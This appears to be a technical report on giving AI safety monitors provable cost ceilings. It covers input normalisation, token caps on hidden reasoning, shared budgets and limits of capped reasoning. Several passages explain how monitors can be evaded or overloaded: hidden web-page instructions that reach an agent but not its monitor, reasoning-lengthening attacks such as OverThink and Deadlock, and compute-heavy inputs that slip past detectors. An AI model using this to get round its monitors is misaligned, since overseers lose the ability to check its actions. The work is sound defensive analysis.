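File paths are a simple example. On many systems, `/home/ana/./plan.txt` and `/home/ana/notes/../plan.txt` both lead to `/home/ana/plan.txt`, because one dot means the current folder and two dots mean the folder above. A rule that protects the file by comparing the text of paths would miss the two longer versions, so the program should shorten every path first. But if `notes` is a symbolic link (a pointer to a folder elsewhere), the two dots lead somewhere else, and the program has to check the disk to find out where.

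Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can encode Å as a single letter, as the symbol for the ångström unit, or as a plain A followed by a combining ring. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines all three as equivalent, and in the form called NFC they all become the single letter.

NFC merges only characters that should always look and behave alike. A looser form, NFKC, also merges variants such as superscripts, so it turns 10⁵ into 105. A monitor checking a quantity could then judge the wrong number. The Unicode Consortium warns programmers not to apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

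Joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, because accents near the join may need reordering or combining. Software that builds a monitor's prompt from separately normalised pieces may therefore have to normalise the joins as well. Before version 4.1 of the standard, some programs that followed its exact wording could also change a few rare sequences when they normalised a string a second time. If a monitor normalised such a text once and an agent's software normalised it twice, they would read different strings.

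### Traffic normalisers

An intrusion detector has to work out how the receiving computer will interpret the packets it sees. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) explains how an attacker can exploit differences in how computers interpret them. In its example, the attacker sends a four-letter word with two different letters for each position. Some computers keep the first letter and others keep the second, and the attacker can also make some packets expire before they arrive.

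With two candidates for each of four letters, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible words, including "root", "nice" and "rice". The detector could analyse all of them in parallel, but k ambiguous letters have 2ᵏ readings, and 30 of them have more than a billion, so an attacker could quickly exhaust the detector's memory and processing capacity.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich's solution was a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of incoming traffic that rewrites it before the detector sees it. In the example, the normaliser could remember the first version of each letter and overwrite any later copy that differs. Both the detector and the receiving computer would then get "noct", and the number of readings would fall from 16 to one. Converting the input to a standard form removes the extra work here because the ambiguity caused it.

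The normaliser makes the two agree by changing what the receiving computer gets, which can interfere with legitimate traffic. Handley and colleagues examined the packet headers field by field and found more than 70 possible normalisations. Many affect only malformed packets, but others have side effects. For example, raising a packet's hop limit ensures that the packet reaches its destination but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that uses low hop limits to map a route.

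They applied normalisation only to the lower layers of network traffic, which deliver data from one computer to another. They considered it impractical for the applications that use the data, because a detector cannot track the state of every application. A language-model monitor works at the application level, where it must judge what a message or command will do.

### Why a standard input can still be expensive

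The textbook slow case for regular expressions, a run of a's followed by a b, is already in standard form. Both letters are ASCII, and all four Unicode normalisation forms leave ASCII text unchanged.

The number of steps also depends on the pattern. Bhuiyan and colleagues compare two patterns on this kind of text. For a text of n characters, backtracking takes about n² steps with `a*a*` and about 2ⁿ with `(aa*)*`. At 30 characters, that is about 900 steps for the first pattern and about a billion for the second. Someone who designs a standard form for text without knowing which pattern will be applied to it cannot rule out such slow cases.

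More generally, suppose a program takes C(x) steps to process input x, and the conversion takes K(x) steps. With canonicalisation, the worst case is the maximum, over all inputs x, of

K(x) + C(c(x)).

The function c only chooses one input from each group of equivalent inputs, so no choice of c helps if every input in a group takes a lot of work to process. The chosen form may even be longer than the original. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that NFC makes a text at most three times as long, but a program that takes quadratic time could do nine times as much work on a text that has tripled in length. A limit on input length therefore has to apply after the conversion as well as before it.

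### Cleaning input for a language-model monitor

The table lists four ways to standardise a monitor's input, from least to most ambitious. The compute needed for reading depends on the number of input tokens, and the compute needed for reasoning depends on the number of tokens the monitor generates.

| Step | Reading cost | Reasoning cost | Risk of losing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible characters and markup | Lower | No limit | Deletes text that the agent may still read |
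| Tokenize consistently | Limited, if text length is limited | No limit | None, if the tokenizer preserves all text |
| Use fixed fields | Limited, if every field is limited | Can be measured for every input if there are few possible values | Leaves out context |
| Paraphrase or summarise | Limited for the monitor, but a second model does extra work | No limit | Omits or misstates a harmful detail |

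A web page can contain comments and zero-width characters that people never see but a language model may read. Removing them shortens the monitor's input, but if the agent still gets the original page, it may follow a hidden instruction that the monitor never saw. A traffic normaliser avoids this problem by changing the only copy that gets through. An operator can likewise give the agent only the cleaned text, or can show the monitor the original with the hidden parts marked. Some invisible characters are legitimate because they control how letters join in Persian and several Indian scripts.

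Tokenization needs a standard form because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A model might receive "cats" as one token or as "cat" followed by "s". The tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) normally chooses one split, but a different one can result if a program tokenizes pieces separately and joins them. Converting a token sequence t back to text and tokenizing it again gives

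c(t) = encode(decode(t)).

If encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the same text, c is idempotent and nothing is lost. Many tokenizers never produce more tokens than the text has bytes, apart from a few control tokens, so a limit on bytes limits how much the monitor reads, but not how much it writes.

Fixed fields restrict the input more than a free description does. The monitor gets a form with entries such as the tool's name, the kind of file and who requested the action. With four fields and ten permitted values for each, there are only 10,000 possible inputs. An operator could run the monitor on all of them and record the length of the longest reasoning. If the monitor always produces the same output for the same input, that length is a worst-case bound. A single free-text field, such as a command for the agent to run, makes this test impossible.

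A standard form can also omit context the monitor needs, such as an earlier message in which the user approved a deletion. This could make the verdict less reliable. It could also lengthen the monitor's reasoning, as missing facts did in Fan and colleagues' tests.

The most ambitious step is to have another model paraphrase or summarise the input. This does not produce a standard form, because two equivalent requests can have different summaries, and summarising a summary usually changes it again. Capping the summary's length limits what the monitor reads, but the summarising model still has to read the whole original and write the summary. If both models run at the same speed and the summary is about as long as the monitor's usual reasoning, the delay roughly doubles.

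Summarizing the input might remove whatever made it slow to judge, but it might also remove the detail that made it dangerous, and the agent would still act on the original. Giving the monitor both versions preserves that detail but makes the monitor's input longer.

### Why meaning has no agreed canonical form

Unicode text has canonical forms because a standards body decides which characters are equivalent, publishes the list and promises to keep the results stable. Whether two requests are equivalent, however, depends on the situation. "Delete the old backups" and "delete last year's backups" mean the same thing only if last year's backups are the only old ones. A program would have to find out which backups exist before it could convert one sentence to the other, and that is part of the work the monitor has to do to judge the request.

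Similarity of meaning also doesn't divide requests into separate groups, because it isn't transitive, as equivalence must be. If x is similar to y, and y to z, x may still not be similar to z. Twenty small changes to a sentence may each preserve its meaning closely enough, yet leave a sentence that means something quite different from the original. A strict rule would treat many ordinary paraphrases as different, and a loose one would eventually merge harmless requests with harmful ones.

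Agents write and run computer programs, and no algorithm can convert every program to a canonical form that represents its behaviour. If such an algorithm c existed, we could decide whether any two programs p and q behave identically by checking whether c(p) = c(q). Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Canonical forms are possible for restricted cases, such as commands from a fixed list with a fixed set of options.

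### Evidence from image recognition

Most tests of input cleaning against slowdown attacks use images. An object detector proposes many boxes that may contain an object, then removes duplicates. An altered image can make it propose far more boxes, which slows duplicate removal. Gu and colleagues report that resizing the attack images cut the time for duplicate removal by about 90% in one detector.

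They also describe a test of four attacks that left 152 to 300 boxes on an image instead of the usual handful. A general-purpose purifier, a model that redraws an image to remove disturbances, reduced the count to five for every attack. JPEG compression was nearly as effective on the same detector, although one attack still left 55 boxes. The compression was less consistent on other detectors.

These results probably overstate the protection. The test counted the boxes that remained after duplicate removal and did not measure the time saved. The attacks also were not designed to get past the cleaning. In *GateDrain*, attacks adapted to the preprocessing defeated all twelve methods tested on the image cascade, although an earlier study had conjectured that such methods would resist attack.

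That cascade was a vision system, so the result is not direct evidence about text. Text looks harder to clean. Image attacks typically add a disturbance that is separate from what the picture shows, and a filter can sometimes remove it while keeping the picture. In a text, the request itself may be what causes the extra computation. Gu and colleagues conclude that image purification cannot counter extra computation caused by a query's meaning, and they say it is untested against attacks carried by prompts.

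### When the cleaning code is slow

Code that standardises input has to process untrusted text, so it needs a worst-case bound of its own. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a legal but meaningless string made up of a digit, 10,000 umlauts, a dot that belongs underneath the first digit, and another digit. The rules require the dot to come before all the umlauts, so a program has to examine all 10,003 characters before it can output the result.

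The Consortium's remedy is an optional format that allows at most 30 combining marks in a row. If a text has more, the program inserts a special character that stops marks from moving past it. The program can then normalise any text using a small, fixed amount of memory. The altered text is no longer strictly equivalent to the original, but ordinary text never triggers the change.

Handley and colleagues expected attacks on their normaliser too. It had to store fragments of a packet until the rest arrived, so an attacker could fill its memory by sending fragments that never formed a complete packet. They limited the memory for fragments and discarded the oldest fragments when that memory was full. An attacker who overloaded the processor could only delay traffic, not get an ambiguous packet through. To keep searches fast, they recommended using hash tables extensively, which Crosby and Wallach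 attacked two years later.

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has had several recent flaws of this kind. In May 2025, its developers fixed a function that removes HTML tags, because it was slow on long runs of incomplete tags. The function now stops with an error if it finds an unusually large number of them. In November 2025, they fixed a possible denial of service in the code that redirects visitors to another page. According to Django's advisory, the cause was Python's NFKC normalisation, which is slow on Windows. This fix was a follow-up to an earlier one, according to the release notes.

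The problem appeared again in March 2026, in Django's form field for web addresses. To decide whether an address needed a prefix such as "https://", the field called a Python function that also performed NFKC normalisation on Windows. Django's developers replaced that call with a simpler test that does no normalisation. As a result, the field no longer handles newlines and tabs inside an address. Django's standard validator still rejects them, but the developers warned anyone using a custom validator not to rely on the old behaviour.

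Another option is to reject text that is not already in standard form. The Unicode Consortium notes that checking for NFC is much faster than converting to it, and that most text passes a quick first check. But this turns away some legitimate users whose software produces a different form.

A similar bug affected vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its code for preparing prompts with images or audio joined lists in a way that could take quadratic time (MITRE, 2025). The developers fixed this in version 0.8.5.

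A month later, they repaired the code that detects a model's tool calls. According to MITRE's record, the flaw was a complicated regular expression that was vulnerable to backtracking. In their advisory, available from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the developers say that the repair reduced the growth in running time from exponential to quadratic, but that the pattern may still cause problems. At a billion steps per second, a quadratic match on 100,000 characters takes about ten seconds.

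GitLab's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2025) describes a flaw in how vLLM handled an optional request setting before tokenization. One request could occupy the server for a long time and delay all the others. Red Hat says that the attacker needed authorised access and that the delay ended when the request finished. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* describes a later flaw that let a single request from an unauthenticated user crash one of the server's worker processes, which in some installations stayed down until someone restarted it.

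A monitor that runs on such software has the same weaknesses. Its token cap does not limit the time spent preparing a prompt or parsing the output, because that code runs outside the model. Even a monitor that writes a single token can therefore delay an agent.

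## Can a reasoning monitor be given a provable cost ceiling?

An operator can prove a cost ceiling for a reasoning monitor without predicting how it will reason. The ceiling is an upper limit on the computation and money that one safety check can use, whatever the input. It follows from limits on how many tokens the monitor may read per call, how many it may generate per call, and how many calls it may make per check. The proof holds only if the software enforces these limits and counts all tokens and calls, including hidden reasoning and retries. The ceiling does not limit how long an agent waits for a verdict.

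### Deriving the ceiling

The formula for a check's total work increases with both the input length and the output length, so the work is greatest when both are at their limits. Suppose each call may read at most N tokens and generate at most M, and each check may make at most K calls. With a and b as before, the total work is at most

K[a(N + M) + b(N + M)(N + M + 1)/2].

Like the limit of 1,000 form fields in PHP, this bound holds whoever wrote the input. The same reasoning gives a ceiling on price. If an input token costs p and a generated token costs q, a check costs at most

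K(pN + qM).

For example, if N = 20,000 at $1 per million input tokens and M = 2,000 at $5 per million generated tokens, one call costs at most $0.02 + $0.01 = $0.03, and a check with two retries costs at most $0.09. The table shows how the ceiling rises with the token cap.

| Token cap (M) | Most one call can cost | Most three calls can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.03 | $0.09 |
| 25,000 | $0.145 | $0.435 |
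| 128,000 | $0.66 | $1.98 |

These figures also limit the amplification factor. If a normal check reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, it costs $0.003, and no input can cost more than 30 times that amount with the smallest cap, or 660 times with the largest. Any cap gives a provable ceiling, but one far above normal use still lets an attacker raise costs substantially.

### Input limits and output limits

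Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits what enters a stage of processing, from an output cap (they call it an emission cap), which limits what leaves it. An output cap may not reduce the work done inside the stage. In the object-detector test described in the previous section, researchers also lowered the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10, which left only 6 to 8 boxes on an attacked image. But the software applied this limit after removing duplicates, so the result doesn't show that duplicate removal took less work. In a system that tracks moving objects, researchers instead placed caps before the computationally intensive comparison step, and tracking time under attack fell from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds.

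Capping a language model's output at M tokens also caps generation at M passes through the model, because each token requires one pass. The output cap doesn't limit the work of reading the prompt, which the model processes in full before generating anything. At the prices above, a monitor that reads a million tokens costs $1 even if it is allowed to write only one. The operator therefore also needs an admission cap, enforced by software that rejects an overlong prompt before the model starts, as Uber's does.

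That software has to count the whole prompt, including the policy, the agent's transcript and any tool descriptions. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a spending limiter for AI agents that estimates the token count from the text's length in bytes. On Anthropic's models, the true count was up to 1.88 times the estimate, so Khan doubled the estimate. Asking the provider for a count is more accurate but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, which is a long time for an agent waiting on a short check. An operator who runs the model locally can avoid that delay by running the tokenizer locally too. The software should still limit the text's length in bytes before tokenizing it, because the tokenizer also has to process untrusted text.

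### Whether the token cap includes hidden reasoning

Khan proves a spending cap for ordinary language models but excludes reasoning models. Khan says providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover, and names OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1. If that were right, M would not limit the length of the reasoning, and the ceiling above would fail.

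According to OpenAI's guide, the `max_output_tokens` setting limits reasoning and final output together. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page likewise describes `max_tokens` as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined. Both companies also offer an effort setting, which influences how much a model reasons but does not guarantee a particular number of tokens.

Older controls differ in how strictly they limit reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes `budget_tokens`, a setting for earlier models, as a target that actual use may not match, with `max_tokens` still the hard ceiling. Google Cloud documents `thinking_budget` as an upper limit on reasoning tokens for models before Gemini 3. Gemini 3 models instead take a `thinking_level`, which doesn't set a number of tokens, so an operator has to rely on the overall output limit. A post by NeonByteNomad on Google's developer forum,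 *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, suggests that this limit covers reasoning too. It reports a Gemini 2.5 Pro call that stopped at the limit after 65,535 reasoning tokens, with no visible answer.

A direct test supports the documentation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as safety judges with a cap of 16 tokens. None returned a valid answer to any of 100 prompts, because they used all 16 tokens on reasoning. If hidden reasoning had been exempt from the cap, they would still have had those tokens for a one-word label.

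The disagreement may come partly from what the limit applies to. Anthropic's `max_tokens` covers one request, and a model that uses tools may make several requests in one turn. The older `budget_tokens` setting covered the whole turn when a model reasoned between tool calls, so it could exceed `max_tokens`. A developer who compared the bill for a turn with the limit for one request could mistakenly think the model had exceeded its limit, even though every request stayed within it.

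Khan's exclusion is therefore too broad for current OpenAI and Anthropic models. An operator can run DeepSeek-R1 on its own servers, where the serving software can count every generated token, hidden or not. With a hosted model, the operator should check the provider's usage records rather than the visible text. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when it returns only a summary of it or none of it. In one example from its documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

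### Counting retries and tool calls

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their users' budgets, in 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. These were mostly failures in ordinary use and did not involve safety monitors. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows where limits tend to fail but not how common overruns are. It has 110 entries when feature requests and acknowledged gaps are included. The largest group, with 27 entries, involved retry loops, although two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the groups.

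K therefore has to include every request sent to the model, including retries that a software library makes automatically. Tool calls also make later prompts longer. Suppose each call's output and a tool result of up to R tokens go into the next prompt. Call number k then reads up to N + (k − 1)(M + R) tokens, and the total input over K calls is at most

KN + (M + R)K(K − 1)/2.

With three calls and tool results of up to 5,000 tokens, the example monitor could read 81,000 tokens instead of 60,000. This raises the cost ceiling from $0.09 to $0.111, plus the cost of the tools.

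An operator can also set a total budget B and let it determine how many calls are possible. In *BOSS* (2026), a method for spending a fixed token budget on reasoning, the software starts a call only if

C + (prompt length + output cap) ≤ B,

where C is the number of tokens used so far. A call can't use more than its prompt length plus its output cap, so the total still can't exceed B when the call ends. The same argument applies to the next call, and so on.

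*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) corrects for price by counting each input token as a fraction of an output token. At the example's prices, an input token counts as one fifth, so a full call uses 20,000/5 + 2,000 = 6,000 units. A budget of 18,000 units covers three full calls or a larger number of shorter ones.

This method works only if the software reserves the maximum cost of each call before making it. Khan tested five existing limiters on an agent stuck in a retry loop, and all five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Some limited the number of steps instead of the money spent, and others checked spending after each call had returned, too late to stop it. Khan's limiter reserved the money first and never exceeded the budget. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned sampling randomness off, but the limiter also stayed within budget in 160 further runs at various randomness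 settings. A four-line Python counter did equally well with a single agent, so the advantage came from reserving first, not from more elaborate software.

Khan lists the assumptions behind this result:

- The input estimate is never below the number of input tokens billed.
- The budget is small enough not to overflow the program's number format.
- The provider enforces the output limit.
- The provider reports usage accurately.
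- Prices do not change during the session.

An operator who runs the model can check most of these directly, but the customer of a hosted model has to trust the provider for the last three. Either way, the ceiling should be enforced on a server that every request must pass through, because any code that called the model directly would bypass a counter inside the agent's own program.

Reserving the maximum also leaves money unused. Khan's estimator reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5. In a trial with a $0.05 limit, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only $0.0404. If a safety monitor refused a task this way, it would give no verdict on the action it was meant to check.

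### Weaker ways to limit reasoning

Some controls shorten reasoning without guaranteeing a maximum. Gu and colleagues rank them by the strength of the guarantee.

| Control | What the operator can rely on |
|---|---|
| Enforced token cap | No response exceeds the cap |
| Statistical stopping rule | The error rate stays below a target, with stated confidence, on inputs like the test data |
| Training for brevity | Responses were shorter in tests |
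| Request in the prompt | No guarantee |

A statistical stopping rule tracks the model's confidence as it reasons. The rule in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) ends the reasoning when confidence is high enough, or when it is rising too slowly for a correct answer to seem likely. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method uses a set of questions with known answers to pick thresholds that meet it.

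The guarantee covers only how often stopping early causes errors, so a response can still run to the maximum length. It also assumes that new inputs resemble the questions used to set the thresholds. An attacker can break that assumption, just as one can break an average-case estimate for a hash table. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical test to a fixed token cap. A cap chosen this way puts a hard limit on tokens for every input and a statistical limit on errors for ordinary inputs.

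Training can make reasoning much shorter. Gu and colleagues cite a method called CoT-Valve, which cut the average reasoning length on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. Such training does not rule out a very long response to an unusual input.

Asking the model in the prompt to limit its reasoning is an even weaker control. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to keep its reasoning within a stated number of tokens. With a target of 256, it averaged 433 tokens and exceeded the target on 82.5% of problems. With a target of 1,024, it averaged 735 but still exceeded the target on 15.7%. A larger model in the same family showed a similar pattern. Verma tested ordinary mathematics problems, so the results do not measure how much an attacker could lengthen the reasoning.

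### Detecting runaway reasoning

An operator could instead let a model reason freely and interrupt it when something goes wrong. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does this. A second language model reads the first one's reasoning step by step as it appears and stops the first model if it finds loops, drift or logical errors. The researchers tested the detector on 100 questions with two published attacks that lengthen reasoning. The table gives the average amplification factor in reasoning tokens.

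| Model under attack | Attack | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OverThink | 3.39 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | OverThink | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

Factors below 1 mean the detector usually stopped the model before it had written as much as it normally would. This saves tokens but leaves the question unanswered. The detector also wrongly interrupted about 1% of 193 examples of correct reasoning, but that figure comes from a detector built on Gemini 3 Flash, whereas the attack tests used GPT-4o.

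The amplification factors count only the first model's reasoning, not the detector's work. With each new step, the detector receives the question and all the earlier steps again, like a monitor that rereads an agent's whole transcript before each action. Unless the server stores its intermediate results, checking 100 steps of 50 tokens each means processing 252,500 tokens of reasoning, although the text is only 5,000 tokens long.

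The detector also needs its own limit. In one failure the researchers describe, the software did not split a looping response into steps, so the detector received the whole loop as one very long step. It correctly identified the loop but hit its output limit while quoting it in full. The response took 50.06 seconds, compared with 41.92 without the detector. The researchers suggest cutting the text into pieces of limited length, which is a kind of cap. A third model watching the detector would need its own limit too, but a simple token counter would not, because its work per token is fixed.

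Detectors can also miss attacks. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which compute-heavy inputs got past three detectors 98.4% to 99.8% of the time, though they caution that this result applies to those particular detectors. A cap works without recognising attacks, so an attacker has no judgement to fool, but it also cuts off legitimate cases that need more than M tokens. An operator can use a detector to reduce the compute a typical attack uses and a cap to set the ceiling, which then has to include the detector's calls.

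### Why separate caps do not limit the whole system

A ceiling on each check does not limit the number of checks. If 100 agents each trigger 1,000 checks a day at the $0.09 ceiling, the daily bill is $9,000. Work can also build up in a part of the system that has no cap. When researchers added an object re-identification step to the tracking system described above, that step took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking under attack, because it ran before the caps applied.

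A system-wide ceiling needs one shared account from which every check reserves its maximum cost. Khan showed how agents can overspend a shared budget without such reservations. Three agents shared 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each read the balance, made a call costing 23 units and then recorded the spending. All three read the balance before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 runs.

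Khan prevented the overrun by letting only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Each agent had to reserve 31 units, its estimated maximum, so only one call fitted within the budget and 37 units went unspent. When Khan divided the same budget equally, each agent had 20 units, too few to reserve a call, so none could run. With a total budget of 100 units, each agent had about 33, and all three calls went ahead. A shared account handles uneven demand better, but one agent can use up money that the others need. Separate allowances prevent that but may leave money with agents that don't need it.

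An attacker can also use up a shared compute budget, as happened with the global limit on escalations in the image cascade. If a monitor has a system-wide compute limit, some checks may not run at all during an attack.

### Why limited work can still take a long time

The ceiling limits the number of operations, but the time they take also depends on how busy the server is and how quickly it can fetch data from memory. If a server generates 100 tokens per second, a response of 2,000 tokens takes 20 seconds. If heavy traffic slows it to 20 tokens per second, the same response takes 100 seconds with the same number of operations. In Uber's tests, the slowest 1% of checks took longer as traffic increased, even though the maximum work per check stayed the same.

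A limit on time needs further guarantees. Suppose each call waits at most Q seconds in a queue, and the server always reads at least r tokens per second and generates at least s. A check then takes at most

K(Q + N/r + M/s)

seconds, plus any time spent in tools or other software. An operator can support these minimum speeds by reserving hardware and limiting how many checks run at once, but a token cap alone does not provide them.

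A timeout limits the wait, but it limits computation only if the server stops generating. If the agent's program merely stops waiting, the model may keep running, so the operator should still count the full M tokens against the budget.

### Charging each step at least its true cost

Ethereum, a blockchain on which thousands of computers run the same programs, has used a ceiling of this kind since 2015. Each instruction is assigned an amount of gas, a unit of computation, and the sender of a transaction sets the maximum gas it can use. If the program runs out, the computers stop it and undo its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas used. A limit on the total gas in each block (a batch of transactions) serves as the shared account.

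The gas limit bounds real work only if each instruction is charged enough gas for the work it does. Suppose instruction i takes tᵢ units of real work and is charged gᵢ units of gas. If tᵢ is never more than r times gᵢ, a program with a gas limit of G does at most rG units of work. A single instruction that is charged too little gas raises r, which raises the worst case for the whole system.

In September 2016, attackers found such an instruction, which looked up the size of another program. This often required a slow read from disk but cost only 20 gas. Every transaction stayed within its gas limit, but the Ethereum Foundation reported that the attackers' transactions used the instruction about 50,000 times per block and that some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to process. New blocks normally arrived about every 14 seconds.

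In October 2016, an upgrade based on Vitalik Buterin's proposal EIP-150 raised the price of that instruction from 20 to 700 gas. At the new price, 50,000 uses would need 35 million gas, several times what a block then allowed. The upgrade also raised the price of reading a stored value from 50 to 200 gas. Developers raised that price to 800 gas in 2019 because growth in stored data had slowed reads.

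A monitor's budget can have the same flaw if it counts every token as the same amount of work. Attention makes later tokens take more work, so the fixed amount has to cover the last token allowed. With N = 20,000 and M = 2,000, that token takes a + 22,000b units of work. For Qwen3.6-27B, this is about 1.18a, so counting every token as 1.18a is enough. With M = 128,000, each token would have to count as about 2.2a.

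The larger risk is work that the budget does not count, such as the slow code in vLLM that ran outside the model. To include it in the ceiling, an operator needs either a separate worst-case bound for that code or a processor-time limit that the server enforces.

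## What does a monitor lose when its reasoning is capped?

A token cap guarantees that a check will stop, but the verdict may be wrong. Some problems need more reasoning as the input grows, so any fixed cap is too small for some larger inputs. Short reasoning seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in ordinary content moderation, but it can reduce it a great deal in mathematics and other multi-step tasks. A monitor can avoid some wrong verdicts by refusing cases it cannot settle within the cap, and an operator can make the agent do part of the work.

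### Stopping without a correct answer

A capped check can end with a right verdict, a wrong verdict or none. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, measured all three outcomes on mathematics problems. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, two small open models ran out of tokens on 88.0% to 99.2% of the problems before giving an answer. Chen and Li then cut the reasoning short, leaving enough tokens for an answer. They also trained the models to work within the cap and withheld answers that looked unreliable. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on one set of problems.

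| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted reasoning | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% |
| Forced answer | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Training under the cap, unreliable answers withheld | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% |

Forcing an answer nearly quadrupled the number of right answers but produced about 26 times as many wrong ones. With a safety monitor, a wrong verdict can do more damage than a missing one, because the surrounding software can detect a missing verdict but not a wrong one.

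Training a model to avoid wrong answers can backfire under a cap. Suppose a right answer earns one point in training, a wrong one costs λ points, and running out of tokens earns nothing. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q),

which is negative when q is below λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model does better by running out of tokens whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. In Chen and Li's tests, models trained with such a penalty ran out more often and gave fewer right answers than models rewarded only for being right. A developer who penalises a monitor's wrong verdicts may similarly end up with one that more often gives no verdict.

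### Why some problems outgrow a fixed cap

The theoretical case against caps has three premises:

1. For some problems, the number of reasoning tokens needed grows without limit as the input grows.
2. A cap allows the same number of tokens, M, however large the input is.
3. The monitor accepts inputs large enough to need more than M tokens.

If all three hold, the monitor cannot judge every input it accepts correctly.

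The first premise follows from how transformers work. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much these extra passes add to what a transformer can compute for an input of length n.

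| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n of memory |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can check, including any pattern Thompson's method can match |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

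These results assume that the model's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The results in the last two rows about what a transformer can do also assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. The advantage of about n reasoning tokens over none depends on the widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth cannot simulate every finite-state machine.

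A monitor limited to a fixed number of reasoning tokens has the same basic limit as one that writes no reasoning at all. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer run a constant number of times is still equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth, however it was trained. They tested this with a problem in which the model must give the order of five objects after n rearrangements, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that wrote down the order after every rearrangement were always right, even with 128 rearrangements. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate orders did no better than guessing.

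*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, a minimum reasoning length for parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. If the reasoning is much shorter than the string, someone can set some of the bits so that the model gives the same answer whatever the remaining bits are. But changing any one of the remaining bits changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some strings. The reasoning therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

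Their proof assumes that each attention head attends to exactly one position and that the numbers of layers and heads stay bounded as inputs grow. Real models spread their attention over many positions, and some idealised models that do this can compute parity without writing anything. But trained transformers struggle with parity on long strings unless they write out intermediate steps. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, models could skip at most about two of every three steps. At that rate, a string of 20,000 bits would need about 6,700 reasoning steps, more than three times what a 2,000-token cap allows.

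The third premise is harder to establish for a real monitor. The theorems describe how the reasoning needed grows with the input's length, so an operator who limits that length may keep every case small enough for the cap. The theorems also don't show which safety judgements need long reasoning. Deciding whether a message is abusive probably doesn't. Working out which folder a long script will delete after renaming several is closer to the rearrangement problem. An operator could have an ordinary program track the names, with very little computation per step. The theorems don't rule this out, because they only limit what the language model can do by itself.

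Results from larger models are less clear. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the rearrangement problem in words, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 62% with four rearrangements to 7.5% with twelve. But beyond eight rearrangements, accuracy was no higher than 7.5% even without that cap, so a larger budget would not have helped there.

### Making the agent supply the proof

A monitor that is allowed to refuse can approve the actions it can verify within its budget and reject the rest. Hard cases then lead to unnecessary refusals instead of dangerous approvals. This may block a lot of legitimate work, but the agent can reduce refusals by making its actions easier to check.

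George Necula developed this idea for untrusted programs in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may use only certain parts of memory. Anyone who wants the computer to run a program must supply a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This check is mechanical, even though finding the proof may be difficult. The owner does not have to trust whoever supplied the program, because a proof that passes the check is valid no matter who wrote it.

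Capping the size of a program and its proof limits the work needed to check them. The computer rejects any program whose proof is too long, as well as any safe program for which nobody has found a proof. These rejections are false alarms, but every program that runs still satisfies the policy.

According to He and colleagues, a transformer can check supplied reasoning in a single pass when each step follows easily from the input and a limited number of earlier steps. In the rearrangement problem, an agent could supply the order after every move, and the checker could compare each order with the one before, making all the comparisons in parallel. If the agent supplies only its conclusion, the checker has to redo all the work.

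Some safety judgements about an agent's actions would fit this arrangement better than others, as the examples below illustrate.

| Claim to check | What the agent could supply | Simple check | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
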